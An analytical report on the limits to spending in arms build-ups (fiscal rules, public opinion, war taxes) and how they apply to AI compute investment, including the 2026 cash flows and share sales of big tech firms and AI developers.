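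Borrowing delays the cost of a military build-up. The IMF's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026) puts the increase in public debt at about 7 points of GDP within three years of the start of a defence spending boom, and 14 points in wartime. According to the Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), tax revenue was still 20% to 30% above its original level more than a decade after a build-up began, and top tax rates were about 15 points higher. Governments seldom fully repealed the new taxes. If these debts and taxes do limit defence spending, they do so after the weapons have arrived.

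Some governments use inflation instead. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, found that the price level and the money supply both rose by nearly 50% in wars and that the real value of government debt fell. Their sample includes civil wars, in which revenue often collapses. A researcher who looked only at debt would miss this and might think the war had cost the treasury little.

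Britain in the 1930s is the clearest case of fiscal limits holding back defence spending. Its debt was above 150% of GDP, mostly because of the First World War, and more than 10% of its workers were unemployed. The Treasury insisted on a balanced budget and repeatedly vetoed requests from defence experts. The government froze other spending to favour the military within that limit, but military spending grew very slowly as a share of GDP until after 1937, when Britain began to run large deficits.

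Nazi Germany borrowed heavily and hid much of the debt. It paid arms makers in bills issued through a shell company called Mefo. The arms makers could cash the bills at private banks, which could pass them on to the central bank, so the debt stayed out of the official budget.

In Richardson's model, strong fatigue on one side can stabilise an arms race for both, but only if the other side responds to restraint with restraint. Germany didn't respond that way, so Britain's fiscal limits slowed only British arms spending.

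Marzian and Trebesch call the British policy a grave mistake and use it to argue that Europe should exempt defence from its fiscal rules today. Their data support the claim that the balanced budget held back British rearmament, but don't show whether faster rearmament would have deterred Hitler.

### The US Budget Control Act

The British Treasury enforced its limit as a convention, but the US Budget Control Act of 2011 put spending limits into law after a standoff in Congress over how much the government could borrow.

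The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped the funding that Congress could approve each year for defence and other programmes through fiscal 2021. It also required a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.2 trillion of further savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would save that amount, half of it from defence. Each party was supposed to find some of those cuts painful enough to make it compromise, but the committee failed in November 2011.

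Congress delayed and reduced the first automatic cut, which took about $43 billion from defence in 2013. From 2014 the mechanism lowered the cap by about $54 billion a year. If Congress approved more than the cap allowed, the administration had to cancel the excess through across-the-board cuts.

Four budget deals, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, then raised the caps, each time for two years. In billions of dollars, the defence caps were:

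| Fiscal year | Before the automatic cut | After the automatic cut | After the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 552 | 498 | 520 |
| 2015 | 566 | 512 | 521 |
| 2016 | 577 | 523 | 548 |
| 2017 | 590 | 536 | 551 |
| 2018 | 603 | 549 | 629 |
| 2019 | 616 | 562 | 647 |
| 2020 | 630 | 576 | 667 |
| 2021 | 644 | 590 | 672 |

In the first four years, the deals reversed about a third of the automatic cuts. In the last four, they reversed all of them and added about $120 billion more, which put the caps above the levels Congress had set in 2011. The rule was meant to force Congress to choose between defence and civilian spending, but each deal raised the caps on both, because neither party would accept an increase for the other's priorities alone.

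War funding was exempt from the caps from the start, because the cap rose by any amount that Congress and the president designated for overseas contingency operations, mainly the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Some of this money paid for ordinary costs that would otherwise have counted towards the cap. The Trump administration's request for 2020 did this openly, asking for about $165 billion of war funding for the Pentagon, of which $98 billion was for the regular budget. Congress refused and raised the cap instead.

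Total US defence spending still fell after the act, from $706 billion in 2011 to $590 billion in 2015, but the caps don't account for all of the fall because American troops were also leaving Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2020 spending had risen to $725 billion. The act therefore seems to have restrained military spending for about five years, rather than the ten Congress had intended.

### Germany and the European Union rewrite their rules

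Germany's limit was harder to change than an act of Congress because it was in the constitution, which can be amended only with a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. The debt brake, adopted in 2009, held the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP.

Germany first got around its borrowing limit by creating a separate €100 billion fund for the armed forces. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, parliament amended the constitution so that borrowing for the fund didn't count towards the limit, which still applied to everything else. In mid-March 2025, The Strategist's *It's been done before* reported that budget rules were still forcing governments to pay for defence increases with taxes or savings elsewhere.

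Within days, Germany changed the rule so that, from March 2025, defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the debt brake. The exemption also covers civil defence, the intelligence services, cybersecurity and aid to countries under illegal attack. The same reform created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and let the states run small deficits. The outgoing parliament passed it before the new one met, because parties that might have blocked it had won more than a third of the new seats.

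Suppose a country with a GDP of €4 trillion wants to spend 3% of it, or €120 billion, on defence. The first €40 billion, or 1% of GDP, has to fit within the ordinary budget. The government can borrow the other €80 billion, and the exemption has no upper limit. The exemption may also help civilian programmes, because Germany's regular defence budget was already somewhat above 1% of GDP and the reform freed the excess for other uses.

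Interest on the new debt still counts towards the ordinary deficit limit. If the country in the example borrowed €80 billion a year for five years at 2.5%, it would then owe €10 billion a year in interest, compared with a deficit limit of €14 billion (0.35% of GDP). The interest would therefore constrain the budget again, and it would restrict civilian spending more than defence.

European Union rules set reference limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt. Becker (2019) argued in *Accidental Rivals?* that these limits could constrain military spending, since the EU can sanction members that break them, while NATO's target of 2% of GDP was only a guideline. A country that belongs to both would have more reason to meet the EU's limits than NATO's target.

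The EU loosened its budget rules in 2025 without rewriting the treaty. Since a reform in 2024, each member has agreed a path for the growth of its public spending, and an escape clause lets it depart from that path in exceptional circumstances. In March 2025 the European Commission invited all members to use the clause for defence. They could exceed their paths by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for four years, as long as the excess went on defence.

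In July 2025 the EU's member governments activated the clause for 15 countries, and Germany followed later that year. France, Italy and Spain, which all had debts of around 100% of GDP or more, were not in the July group. A government that worries about its lenders gains little from permission to borrow. But debt alone doesn't explain who took part, because Greece and Belgium were also heavily indebted and did use the clause.

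Germany and the EU most likely changed their budget rules because they felt more threatened after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubted American protection. In the American case, bargaining between the parties seems to have mattered at least as much as any threat. None of the three rules stopped a majority determined to spend more, though loosening the German one took two attempts and three years.

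### Borrowing states and borrowing companies

None of the research on military budgets was about companies, but some of it applies to AI compute, and the problem of reverse causation applies directly. Companies that build the most data centres will tend to owe the most, so an analyst who finds that debt and capital expenditure rise together learns very little about whether lenders are holding the companies back.

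Companies are less able than governments to raise revenue after borrowing. A government that borrows for weapons can raise taxes later, and the historical record suggests that it will. A company can repay only with money from customers or new investors. If AI revenue comes late, a company that borrowed first, as governments usually do, could run out of credit, which seldom happens to a creditworthy state.

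A limit's strength also depends on who can change it. Congress, the German parliament and the EU's governments could all loosen rules they had set for themselves. A company's own spending plan is even easier to change, as the guidance for 2026 showed. But a borrower can't change the terms of a loan without the lender's consent, so a limit in a loan contract may hold better under pressure from rivals than one in a constitution.

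The IMF warns that higher public debt can crowd out private investment, so a defence build-up might make data centres more expensive to finance. For governments' own spending on compute, the effect depends partly on how they classify it. A public computing centre for universities would have to compete with pensions and schools for whatever the budget rules still allow. Under Germany's new rule, a military or intelligence programme could buy the same chips with debt that doesn't count towards the borrowing limit.

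## Public opinion as a brake on defence spending

Richardson's concept of fatigue also included the weariness of the people who pay for arms. Debt figures don't measure that weariness, but polls do, roughly. American pollsters have asked since 1937 whether the country spends too much or too little on defence, and the answers have changed a great deal.

*Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (Kriesberg and Klein, 1980) reports that 20% of the public wanted less military spending in 1937 and 10% did in 1939, as war approached. In the 1950s the share was steady at about 20%. Between late 1968 and early 1971, in the later stages of the Vietnam War, more than half of the people with an opinion thought the country was spending too much. By 1978 only 24% thought so, and 30% thought it was spending too little.

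Public opposition to defence spending doesn't look much like Richardson's fatigue, which grows in proportion to the arms a country already has. It fell in the dangerous years before the Second World War and rose late in a long war, so events abroad seem to matter at least as much as the size of the arsenal.

### Whether budgets follow the polls

Hartley and Russett (1992), in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, tested whether changes in public opinion lead to changes in US military spending, controlling for Soviet military spending, the gap between Soviet and American spending, the federal deficit, and how hostile or cooperative the Soviet Union was towards the United States. They found that changes in opinion consistently affected changes in spending. Opinion had a smaller effect than Soviet spending or the gap did, and a larger effect than the deficit or Soviet behaviour did.

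On this ranking, public weariness restrained American arming more than deficits did, but a rival's build-up could outweigh it. The United States could borrow easily throughout the Cold War, though, and the deficit might well rank higher in a country with poor credit. The importance of Soviet spending is a little surprising, because Nikolaidou reports that researchers found no action-reaction pattern between the superpowers. Hartley and Russett also include opinion and the deficit, which may partly explain the difference.

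The Reagan administration's first defence budget shows in more detail how public opinion affects defence spending. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan a month later. During the 1980 election campaign, Americans who wanted more defence spending outnumbered those who wanted less by about 40 percentage points.

Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared 108 members of the House of Representatives. He used three votes on the 1982 budget to estimate how much each member wanted to spend, and a 1980 survey to place each member's constituents on a scale from −3 (greatly decrease defence spending) to +3 (greatly increase it). A member whose district was one point higher on the scale wanted to spend $12.87 billion more, after allowing for the member's party, Reagan's local vote, and the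 taxes and Pentagon money in the member's state. The national average was 1.235, so Bartels estimated the total effect of opinion as:

1.235 × $12.87 billion ≈ $15.9 billion

The budget rose by $16.3 billion after inflation, to $199.7 billion, so opinion would account for nearly all of the increase. Bartels put the combined effect of close races, seats that changed party and Reagan's personal influence at less than $1 billion. Members in safe seats followed their voters' opinions almost as closely as members in marginal seats, so fear of losing an election can't be the whole explanation. Bartels suggests that a sense of duty may have contributed, or that the same events persuaded both voters and politicians.

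The $15.9 billion estimate is much less certain than it looks. If we take the standard error of Bartels's main coefficient at face value, the 95% range for the national effect runs from about $2 billion to $30 billion. Bartels considers his figure a lower bound, partly because Congress had already raised the 1981 budget in response to the same public demand. But a comparison of districts shows only that members from districts keener on defence spending wanted to spend more than other members did. Even if the whole country had been indifferent, the invasion of Afghanistan might have persuaded Congress to spend more.

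Public opinion also pushed this budget up. In principle, the same estimate implies that a reluctant public would have meant a smaller budget. However, 107 of the 108 districts favoured an increase, so Bartels had almost no examples of members whose voters wanted cuts.

Polls alone have not reliably predicted defence spending. Brauer (1994), in *Public opinion*, tested a model that predicts the growth of US defence outlays from the balance of poll answers, adjusted for the share of people who were content with current spending or had no opinion. Its proponents had claimed that it predicted accurately from the mid-1960s through the 1980s. Brauer found that after 1986 it often got even the direction of spending wrong.

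Public opinion and defence budgets are linked outside the United States too. *Representing Defense* covers five democracies, including several in Western Europe, and finds that public support was the most consistently significant influence on defence budgets. This doesn't contradict Hartley and Russett's ranking, because the most consistent influence need not be the largest.

### The public as a thermostat

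When people tell a pollster that the country spends too little on defence, they are comparing what it spends with what they would like it to spend. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, wrote this as:

R = P* − P

P is the spending in place, P* is the spending the public prefers, and R is the relative preference that polls measure. A thermostat turns the heat on when a room is colder than its setting and off once the room is warm enough. Likewise, R should fall when spending rises, even if nobody has changed their mind about how much is enough. Wlezien assumes only that some people want more spending than others, not that they have a specific budget figure in mind.

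In this invented example, the public wants to spend 120 on defence and the government spends 80. Each year the government closes half of the previous year's gap. In year 2 a rival invades a neighbour, and the public now wants to spend 150.

| Year | Spending wanted (P*) | Spending in place (P) | Relative preference (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 150 | 110 | 40 |
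| 3 | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| 4 | 150 | 140 | 10 |

Demand for more spending halves between years 0 and 1 because the public is getting what it wanted, though a newspaper might report that the public was turning against defence. In year 2 demand is back at 40, although spending is more than a third higher than at the start. R turns negative only if spending exceeds what the public wants. If existing contracts carried spending to 160 in year 5, R would be −10, and the government would cut spending by 5 the following year.

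This kind of brake keeps spending near the target, P*, but does not limit P* itself. As shown earlier, closing a fixed share of the gap between spending and P* each year also produces Richardson's equation. If voters set the target and a rival's arms frighten them, public opinion accounts for both the fear and fatigue terms in that equation.

Wlezien tested the idea on American polls and defence appropriations (the sums that Congress approves) from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as net support, the percentage of people who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". Nobody can observe P* directly, so he used net dislike of the Soviet Union, the percentage of Americans who disliked it minus the percentage who liked it. His estimates were:

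Change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66 × (this year's change in net dislike) + 0.60 × (last year's change in net dislike) − 2.70 × (percentage growth in appropriations after inflation)

If feelings about the Soviet Union don't change, net support rises by 11.5 points when Congress freezes appropriations and falls by 15.5 points (11.53 − 27.0) when appropriations grow by 10%. Net support stays level when growth is 11.53/2.70, or about 4.3% a year. At that pace, spending would double in about 17 years without reducing public support. Wlezien notes that this is faster than the economy grew on average. His estimates therefore suggest a limit on how fast defence spending can grow, but no fixed ceiling on its level.

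Public opinion limits defence spending considerably less when people are afraid. A 10-point rise in net dislike adds 6.6 points of net support for spending in the same year and 6.0 in the next. That is enough to offset nearly 5 extra percentage points of growth in appropriations.

These results rest on only 15 annual observations, but they are fairly robust. The coefficient on appropriations shrinks from −2.70 to −2.46 without 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, and to −2.26 when Wlezien adds 1974–76. People responded to appropriations rather than to the money the Pentagon later spent, presumably because they learned about appropriations from the news. The response was similar across education levels.

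The thermostatic effect was much weaker for other kinds of spending. A 1% rise in total social appropriations lowered net support for social programmes by only 0.18 points, and people mostly didn't respond to the budget of the programme they were asked about. Wlezien found no reliable response to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration. Public opinion seems to restrain spending only when people hear about the budget and care about it.

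The brake also works only if politicians respond, which may take years. Wlezien observed that American preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s, then in a liberal direction through the 1980s. If policy had followed opinion closely, R would have returned to balance quickly instead of swinging for a decade at a time.

In *The American Public's Defense Spending Preferences in the Post-Cold War Era*, Bartels (1994) reports that both the public and Congress had cooled markedly on higher defence spending by the end of 1981, Reagan's first year in office. Yet Bartels also shows that real spending kept growing by more than 6% a year, from less than $250 billion in fiscal 1980 to almost $350 billion in fiscal 1986. It then levelled off until 1989. The delay arose partly because much of the 1982 increase went to new weapons programmes whose costs were spread over several years.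 If public opinion eventually stopped the growth, it took more than four years to do so.

### Fear and the price of peace

The end of the Cold War let Bartels see what happens to P* when a threat disappears. Real defence outlays (P) were similar in 1992 and 1982–84, so any large difference in what people told pollsters should have come from P*.

Support for defence spending fell by only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, about a tenth of its length. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.10. Bartels thought the drop was unimpressive compared with the collapse of the Soviet Union. Most of the drop came from people who were well informed about politics, while the least informed 60% or so changed their views relatively little.

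That can be reconciled with Wlezien's finding that people at every level of education responded to defence budgets. A person can notice that Congress has given the Pentagon a lot of money without having thought through how many tanks the country needs after the end of communism.

P* may therefore rise faster than it falls. In the first half of 1980, support for more defence spending grew from a small plurality to a majority, while the disappearance of the main enemy produced only a modest decline over several years. Pollsters used different questions in the two cases, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the asymmetry that Cappella Zielinski, Fordham and Schilde found in military budgets.

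A rise in P* can also reduce support for other spending. Wlezien found that when fear of the Soviet Union added 10 points to net support for defence, net support for social programmes fell by about 1 point. Greater demand for social spending, however, did not change support for defence. He concluded that Americans put defence first and adjusted their other preferences around it.

European governments are now testing how far that holds elsewhere. For *‘Guns Versus Butter’ in Public Opinion*, Sacchi, Buzzelli and de la Porte (2025) surveyed people in 10 advanced democracies to find out whether they see a trade-off between military and welfare spending, and which personal and national circumstances shape their views. They consider the welfare state a likely target for cuts because military spending is rising sharply while budgets are tight. If European voters share the priorities Wlezien found,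 the threat from Russia would weaken their resistance to such cuts, but if they are more attached to welfare, the cuts could turn them against rearmament.

### Who leads whom

A sceptic could accept all of these correlations and still deny that the public restrains officials. Officials know more about foreign armies than voters do. They could decide on a larger budget, warn the public about the enemy, and then cite the polls as a reason to pass the budget.

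Kriesberg and Klein discuss a theory by Gamson and Modigliani that educated people who follow the news absorb the views of political leaders and the media. If they do, support for arms should follow official policy. Kriesberg and Klein cite some evidence for the theory, such as a study of 1952 and 1964 survey data in which regular newspaper readers were more willing to support military force at a time when both parties backed it.

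Hartley and Russett tested whether the government systematically manipulated opinion on military spending and found no evidence that it did. Wlezien's results also count against the simplest version of the theory, that officials could persuade the public to want whatever they bought. If that were true, support for more spending should have stayed steady or risen as appropriations grew, but it fell.

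Neither test rules out a subtler version, in which leaders first raise P* by making the enemy seem more dangerous and then pass the budget. R would then fall just as the thermostat predicts. Wlezien measured threat by how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, which presidents had plenty of influence over. Witko, in *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending*, notes that researchers have seldom separated the effect of events from the effect of what politicians said about them. If leaders can shift public opinion, it is a weaker limit on their spending.

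Hartley and Russett also averaged all of a year's polls into one figure. Congress usually settles the defence budget late in the calendar year, and by December the polls already reflect most of the public's response, so the average mixes answers from before and after the decision. Wlezien argues that this is one reason Hartley and Russett found no thermostat, and that averaging also exaggerates how closely policy follows opinion. If he is right, their ranking of opinion above the deficit is less secure.

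Opinion and spending may also both respond to the same foreign events. Hartley and Russett dealt with this by including Soviet spending and behaviour in their analysis. Bartels compared districts, which all faced the same Soviet Union in 1981, so the Soviet threat alone can't explain why members from some districts wanted to spend more than others. But he could not tell whether members were following their average voter, influential people in their districts, or their own convictions.

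### Naming the bill

Pollsters usually ask about spending without mentioning who will pay. Bartels points out that in 1981 Americans wanted more defence, but also social programmes, lower taxes and fiscal responsibility. Congress could not deliver all of these at once. To find out how much cost reduces support for spending, researchers have to include a cost in the question.

In *Borrowing Support for War* (2017), Flores-Macías and Kreps used experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare support for wars financed by taxes and by debt. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Kreps said that support for the same war was about 16% lower with a war tax. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* puts the drop at around 15% and reports that it was consistent across political parties, types of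 conflict and the countries studied.

Both sources give the drop as a percentage, but Kreps illustrated it with a fall from 50% support to 35%, which is 15 percentage points. If the drop is in percentage points, a war tax drives away nearly a third of a war's supporters. A 16% relative fall from 50% would leave support at 42%. Either drop could decide a close vote in a legislature, but only the larger one would turn an evenly divided country into a clearly opposed one.

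The experiments concern wars, and people may react differently to a peacetime defence budget. It is also unclear how much of the drop in support reflects weariness of war. Kreps said that when the researchers asked Americans why they opposed the tax, some wondered whether a tax on walking or breathing would come next. That sounds like a dislike of new taxes in general, which a politician would face whatever the money was for. The distinction may not matter much to whether public opinion restrains spending, since a government that can't raise the tax has to borrow or do less.

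Governments can usually borrow to pay for defence, which weakens public opinion as a constraint when they decide how much to spend. Kreps described how President Johnson put off a tax for the Vietnam War because he feared it would turn people against the war and draw scrutiny to his social programmes. The tax he eventually introduced was the last American war tax.

Public support for defence spending may weaken once it has to be paid for. DiGiuseppe told the Niskanen Center that in his preliminary pilot studies, military cuts were a fairly popular way to reduce the deficit. He also said that such cuts face obstacles because contractors spread their work across many congressional districts, which gives each district a reason to defend the programme.

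### Spending that nobody votes on

In all of these studies, public opinion affects spending through the elected politicians who set the budget. No legislature approves Amazon's or Meta's capital expenditure, so the estimates for defence budgets don't apply directly to compute investment.

The war-tax experiments may still help predict which costs people will resist. Private money pays for most data centres, so the public gets no bill for them and, as with a war fought on credit, has little reason to object to the expense. A higher electricity bill is more like a war tax because it is visible and can arrive during construction. If this analogy holds, a company could avoid much of the opposition by covering the utility's extra costs itself, and still build as much.

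The thermostatic model of public opinion is harder to apply to AI investment. Americans responded to defence spending because news about a large national budget reached them every year, but they barely responded to the budgets of individual social programmes. AI investment is split among several companies and hundreds of sites, so people may notice a project near their home without having a view on whether the national total is too high.

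National rivalry could weaken resistance to building more compute, even among a well-informed public. If Americans come to see compute as a contest with China, the amount they want may rise as the country builds more, as happened with weapons in 1980.

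## When spending exceeds company cash flow

When a company's planned spending exceeds its operating cash flow, it usually starts with the least painful way to cover the gap. It stops buying back shares, then draws on its reserves, and finally borrows or issues new shares. It can combine these steps, but outsiders can refuse it money only when it borrows or issues shares.

The biggest builders of AI compute are already most of the way to spending more than their cash flow. Murugaboopathy's count for Reuters covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in the first nine months of the year. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and the first two for 2025 are calculated from his growth rates and surplus.

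| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | about 421 | 542.9 |
| Capex | about 277 | 556.9 |
| Free cash flow | 143.5 | −14.0 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 |
| Left after dividends and buybacks | 27.8 | −64.6 |

The five companies' capex doubled while their operating cash flow grew 29%. Capex exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. The companies saved $68.2 billion, almost five times the free cash flow deficit, by cutting buybacks 83%, but they still had to find $64.6 billion from reserves, loans or share sales.

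Alphabet and Meta can't free up more cash by cutting share buybacks because they have already stopped them. They bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026. Amazon has not bought back any since 2022, so nearly all of the remaining $13.6 billion of buybacks is Microsoft's. Dividends are harder to cut because investors treat them as a commitment.

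A company with large reserves can keep spending more than its cash flow for longer. Meta (2026) reported about $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, and $97 billion of operating cash flow over nine months, an annual rate of about $129 billion. If its operating cash flow grew 29% in 2027, to $167 billion, and its capex grew 50% from the middle of its 2026 range, to $210 billion, the gap would be $43 billion that year. The reserves would cover a gap of that size for a little under two years.

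### How fast the gap could grow

The same calculation works for all five companies. If capex grows at a rate c and operating cash flow at a rate f, the gap for the first nine months of 2027, in billions of dollars, is:

556.9 × (1 + c) − 542.9 × (1 + f)

If operating cash flow grows 29% again and capex grows 50%, the gap is 835.4 − 700.3, or about $135 billion. Other growth rates give very different results, and a negative number means the companies have cash left over:

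| Capex growth | Cash flow grows 15% | Cash flow grows 29% | Cash flow grows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72 | −4 | −64 |
| 50% | 211 | 135 | 75 |
| 75% | 350 | 274 | 215 |
| 100% | 489 | 413 | 354 |

Each extra percentage point of capex growth widens the gap by about $5.6 billion, and each extra point of cash flow growth narrows it by about $5.4 billion, so the gap depends mainly on the difference between the two rates. If both were 29%, the gap would be only $18 billion despite the higher spending.

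Forecasts for 2027 cover much of this range. Fitzgerald thinks the four biggest spenders are likely to reach $1 trillion of capex, up about 37%. Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business report, gives an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, up about 78%. If the five companies' capex grew at these rates and their cash flow grew 29%, capex would exceed cash flow by roughly $63 billion in the first case and $290 billion in the second. Dividends at the current level would add $37 billion to either gap.

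The credit-rating agency S&P Global forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the five companies plus SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029, according to Yicai. If that is right, the companies will depend on outside funding for several years, and a refusal by lenders or investors in any of those years could limit their spending.

### The third-quarter results

Three of the four biggest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (in billions of dollars):

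| | Free cash flow | Share price after the results | Spending plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | Down nearly 7% at one point in after-hours trading | 2026 unchanged, "meaningfully more" in 2027 |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | Down 12.6%, its largest one-day fall ever | 2026 unchanged, a significant increase in 2027 |
| Meta | −2.1 | Down 7% | Bottom of the 2026 range raised by $5 billion, no figure for 2027 |
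| Microsoft | +18.6 | Investors welcomed the results | 2026 lowered by $5 billion because of late deliveries |

Together the four ran a deficit of about $26 billion in the quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, they still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow over twelve months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

Amazon had operating cash flow of $42.4 billion in the third quarter and paid $75.9 billion in capex, leaving a shortfall of $33.5 billion. Its free cash flow for the twelve months to September was −$42.4 billion, compared with +$14.8 billion a year before. Some reports mistakenly give the annual deficit as the quarterly one, perhaps because the quarter's operating cash flow was also $42.4 billion.

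None of the four companies cut its plans to save money. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the quarter because deliveries were late. Tesla, which also buys AI chips, lowered its expected 2026 capex from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion. But Tesla spends much less than the four, and its capex for the first nine months was still well above the previous year's.

Shares fell at the three companies with negative free cash flow and rose at the one with positive free cash flow, but AI spending may not be the only reason. Alphabet also missed forecasts for advertising revenue, and its profit fell by about 25%, mainly because its investments in other companies lost value. Its cash deficit wasn't all due to data centres, since it had also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up an inventory of its own AI chips for sale.

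Meta is a better example of investors objecting to the spending itself. Its shares fell after it raised the low end of its spending range, even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026). Amazon's shares also fell, even though its cloud revenue grew 39%, the fastest in nearly five years. Chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that Amazon could fund its plan.

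### What a falling share price changes

A fall in the share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares. After a 12.6% fall, Alphabet would have to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, and existing shareholders would own less of the company. But a fall takes no cash out of a company, so a company that doesn't need to sell shares can ignore it for some time.

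Investors may also react late, because many pay more attention to profit than to cash. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan wrote to clients that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]".

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers every year and expects them to last six years. It pays the full amount at once but charges only $10 billion against its profit in the first year. The charge rises to $20 billion in the second year, when the company buys a second batch, and reaches $60 billion in the sixth. Profits can therefore look healthy long after free cash flow has turned negative, and by the time they fall, most of the servers are already running.

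The end of buybacks may bring some of this pressure forward. Buybacks raise earnings per share by dividing profit among fewer shares. According to Murugaboopathy, they had been adding about 2% a year to Alphabet's earnings per share. Without them, Alphabet's profit must grow faster to produce the same growth in earnings per share, just as the charges for new data centres start to rise.

### Meta's share sale

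On October 26, four days after its shares fell 7%, Meta asked investors for more money. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that about $60 billion would come from new non-voting shares, and the announced total rose to $97.5 billion when Meta enlarged the sale. The company's releases confirm the plan but show that most of the money has not been raised or promised.

| | Amount | When Meta gets the money |
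|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares paying 6.5% a year | $12.5 billion | When the sale closes, due on October 29, 2026 |
| Ordinary shares sold forward | About $24.9 billion | By November 19, 2027 |
| Gradual sale of non-voting shares | About $60 billion | Planned for 2027, with no agreement yet |

In a forward sale, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors now, and the company delivers new shares and collects the money later. Meta pays about $810 million a year in dividends on the preferred shares until they convert to common stock in August 2029.

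Meta sold the ordinary shares at $625 each and increased that part of the offer from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. The price was less than 1% below that day's close of $630.56. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* reports that the stock had closed down nearly 2%. Investors had pushed Meta's share price down because of its spending, but within days they helped fund that spending on terms favorable to the company. The full $97.5 billion would be only about 6% of Meta's market value.

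Some buyers of Meta's new shares are also its suppliers. Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom together were interested in buying up to $5 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Meta will spend some of the money on chips, which gives chip companies a reason to buy that other investors lack. They may keep investing after others have lost interest, so the share sale is a weaker test of investor confidence.

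Meta's other shareholders can't stop the spending by voting either, because Mark Zuckerberg has 60.6% of the votes while owning 13.4% of the company, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, reports that holding companies with 56.1% of the votes approved the new class of shares by written consent, so the other shareholders' votes were unnecessary.

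A committee of independent directors had proposed that Zuckerberg's extra votes should expire if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake. He refused and told the committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his control.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta had therefore limited its spending as well as protected it, because the company could sell only so many voting shares before he objected. The non-voting class removes that limit without giving anyone else more power. At Amazon and Microsoft, no founder holds a majority of the votes, so shareholders could in principle replace the board.

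Buyers of non-voting shares can still demand a lower price. When Google created such a class, shareholders sued, and the company settled by agreeing to compensate holders if the new shares traded more than 1% below the voting shares over the first year. A 1% discount would do little to restrain Meta's spending. A much larger discount might, but buyers would demand one only if they expected Zuckerberg to waste their money, and they don't seem to expect that now.

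### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so they need money more for monthly bills than for buildings. Neither has an advertising business to help cover those bills. Investors have recently treated them quite differently.

OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $15–20 billion after reassessing investor demand, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had received about $11 billion by November 6, and Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* later put the round at $15 billion. OpenAI has also delayed its stock-market listing, which investors now expect in 2027. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from the company about the new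 round, so these figures come from unnamed sources.

This is the clearest recent case of investors giving an AI developer less than it asked for. But the new valuation was still 47% higher than in March, so they hadn't turned against the company.

OpenAI's losses suggest how much the smaller round matters. In the third quarter, it took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock compensation. $15 billion would cover about four months of such losses, but the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March would cover nearly three years if investors pay all of it in cash. Investors' reluctance in November may therefore not affect its spending for some time, unless its compute bills grow much faster than its revenue.

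Anthropic raised money more easily less than two weeks later. It sold shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that a private sale brought in another $26 billion. But some investors had earlier expected a higher valuation of about $2 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

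Anthropic did not need the money to keep its current business running. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at +$3.9 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. The company lost about $104 billion in the first nine months, but *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (CiOL, 2026) attributes $94.3 billion of that to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss was about $1.3 billion.

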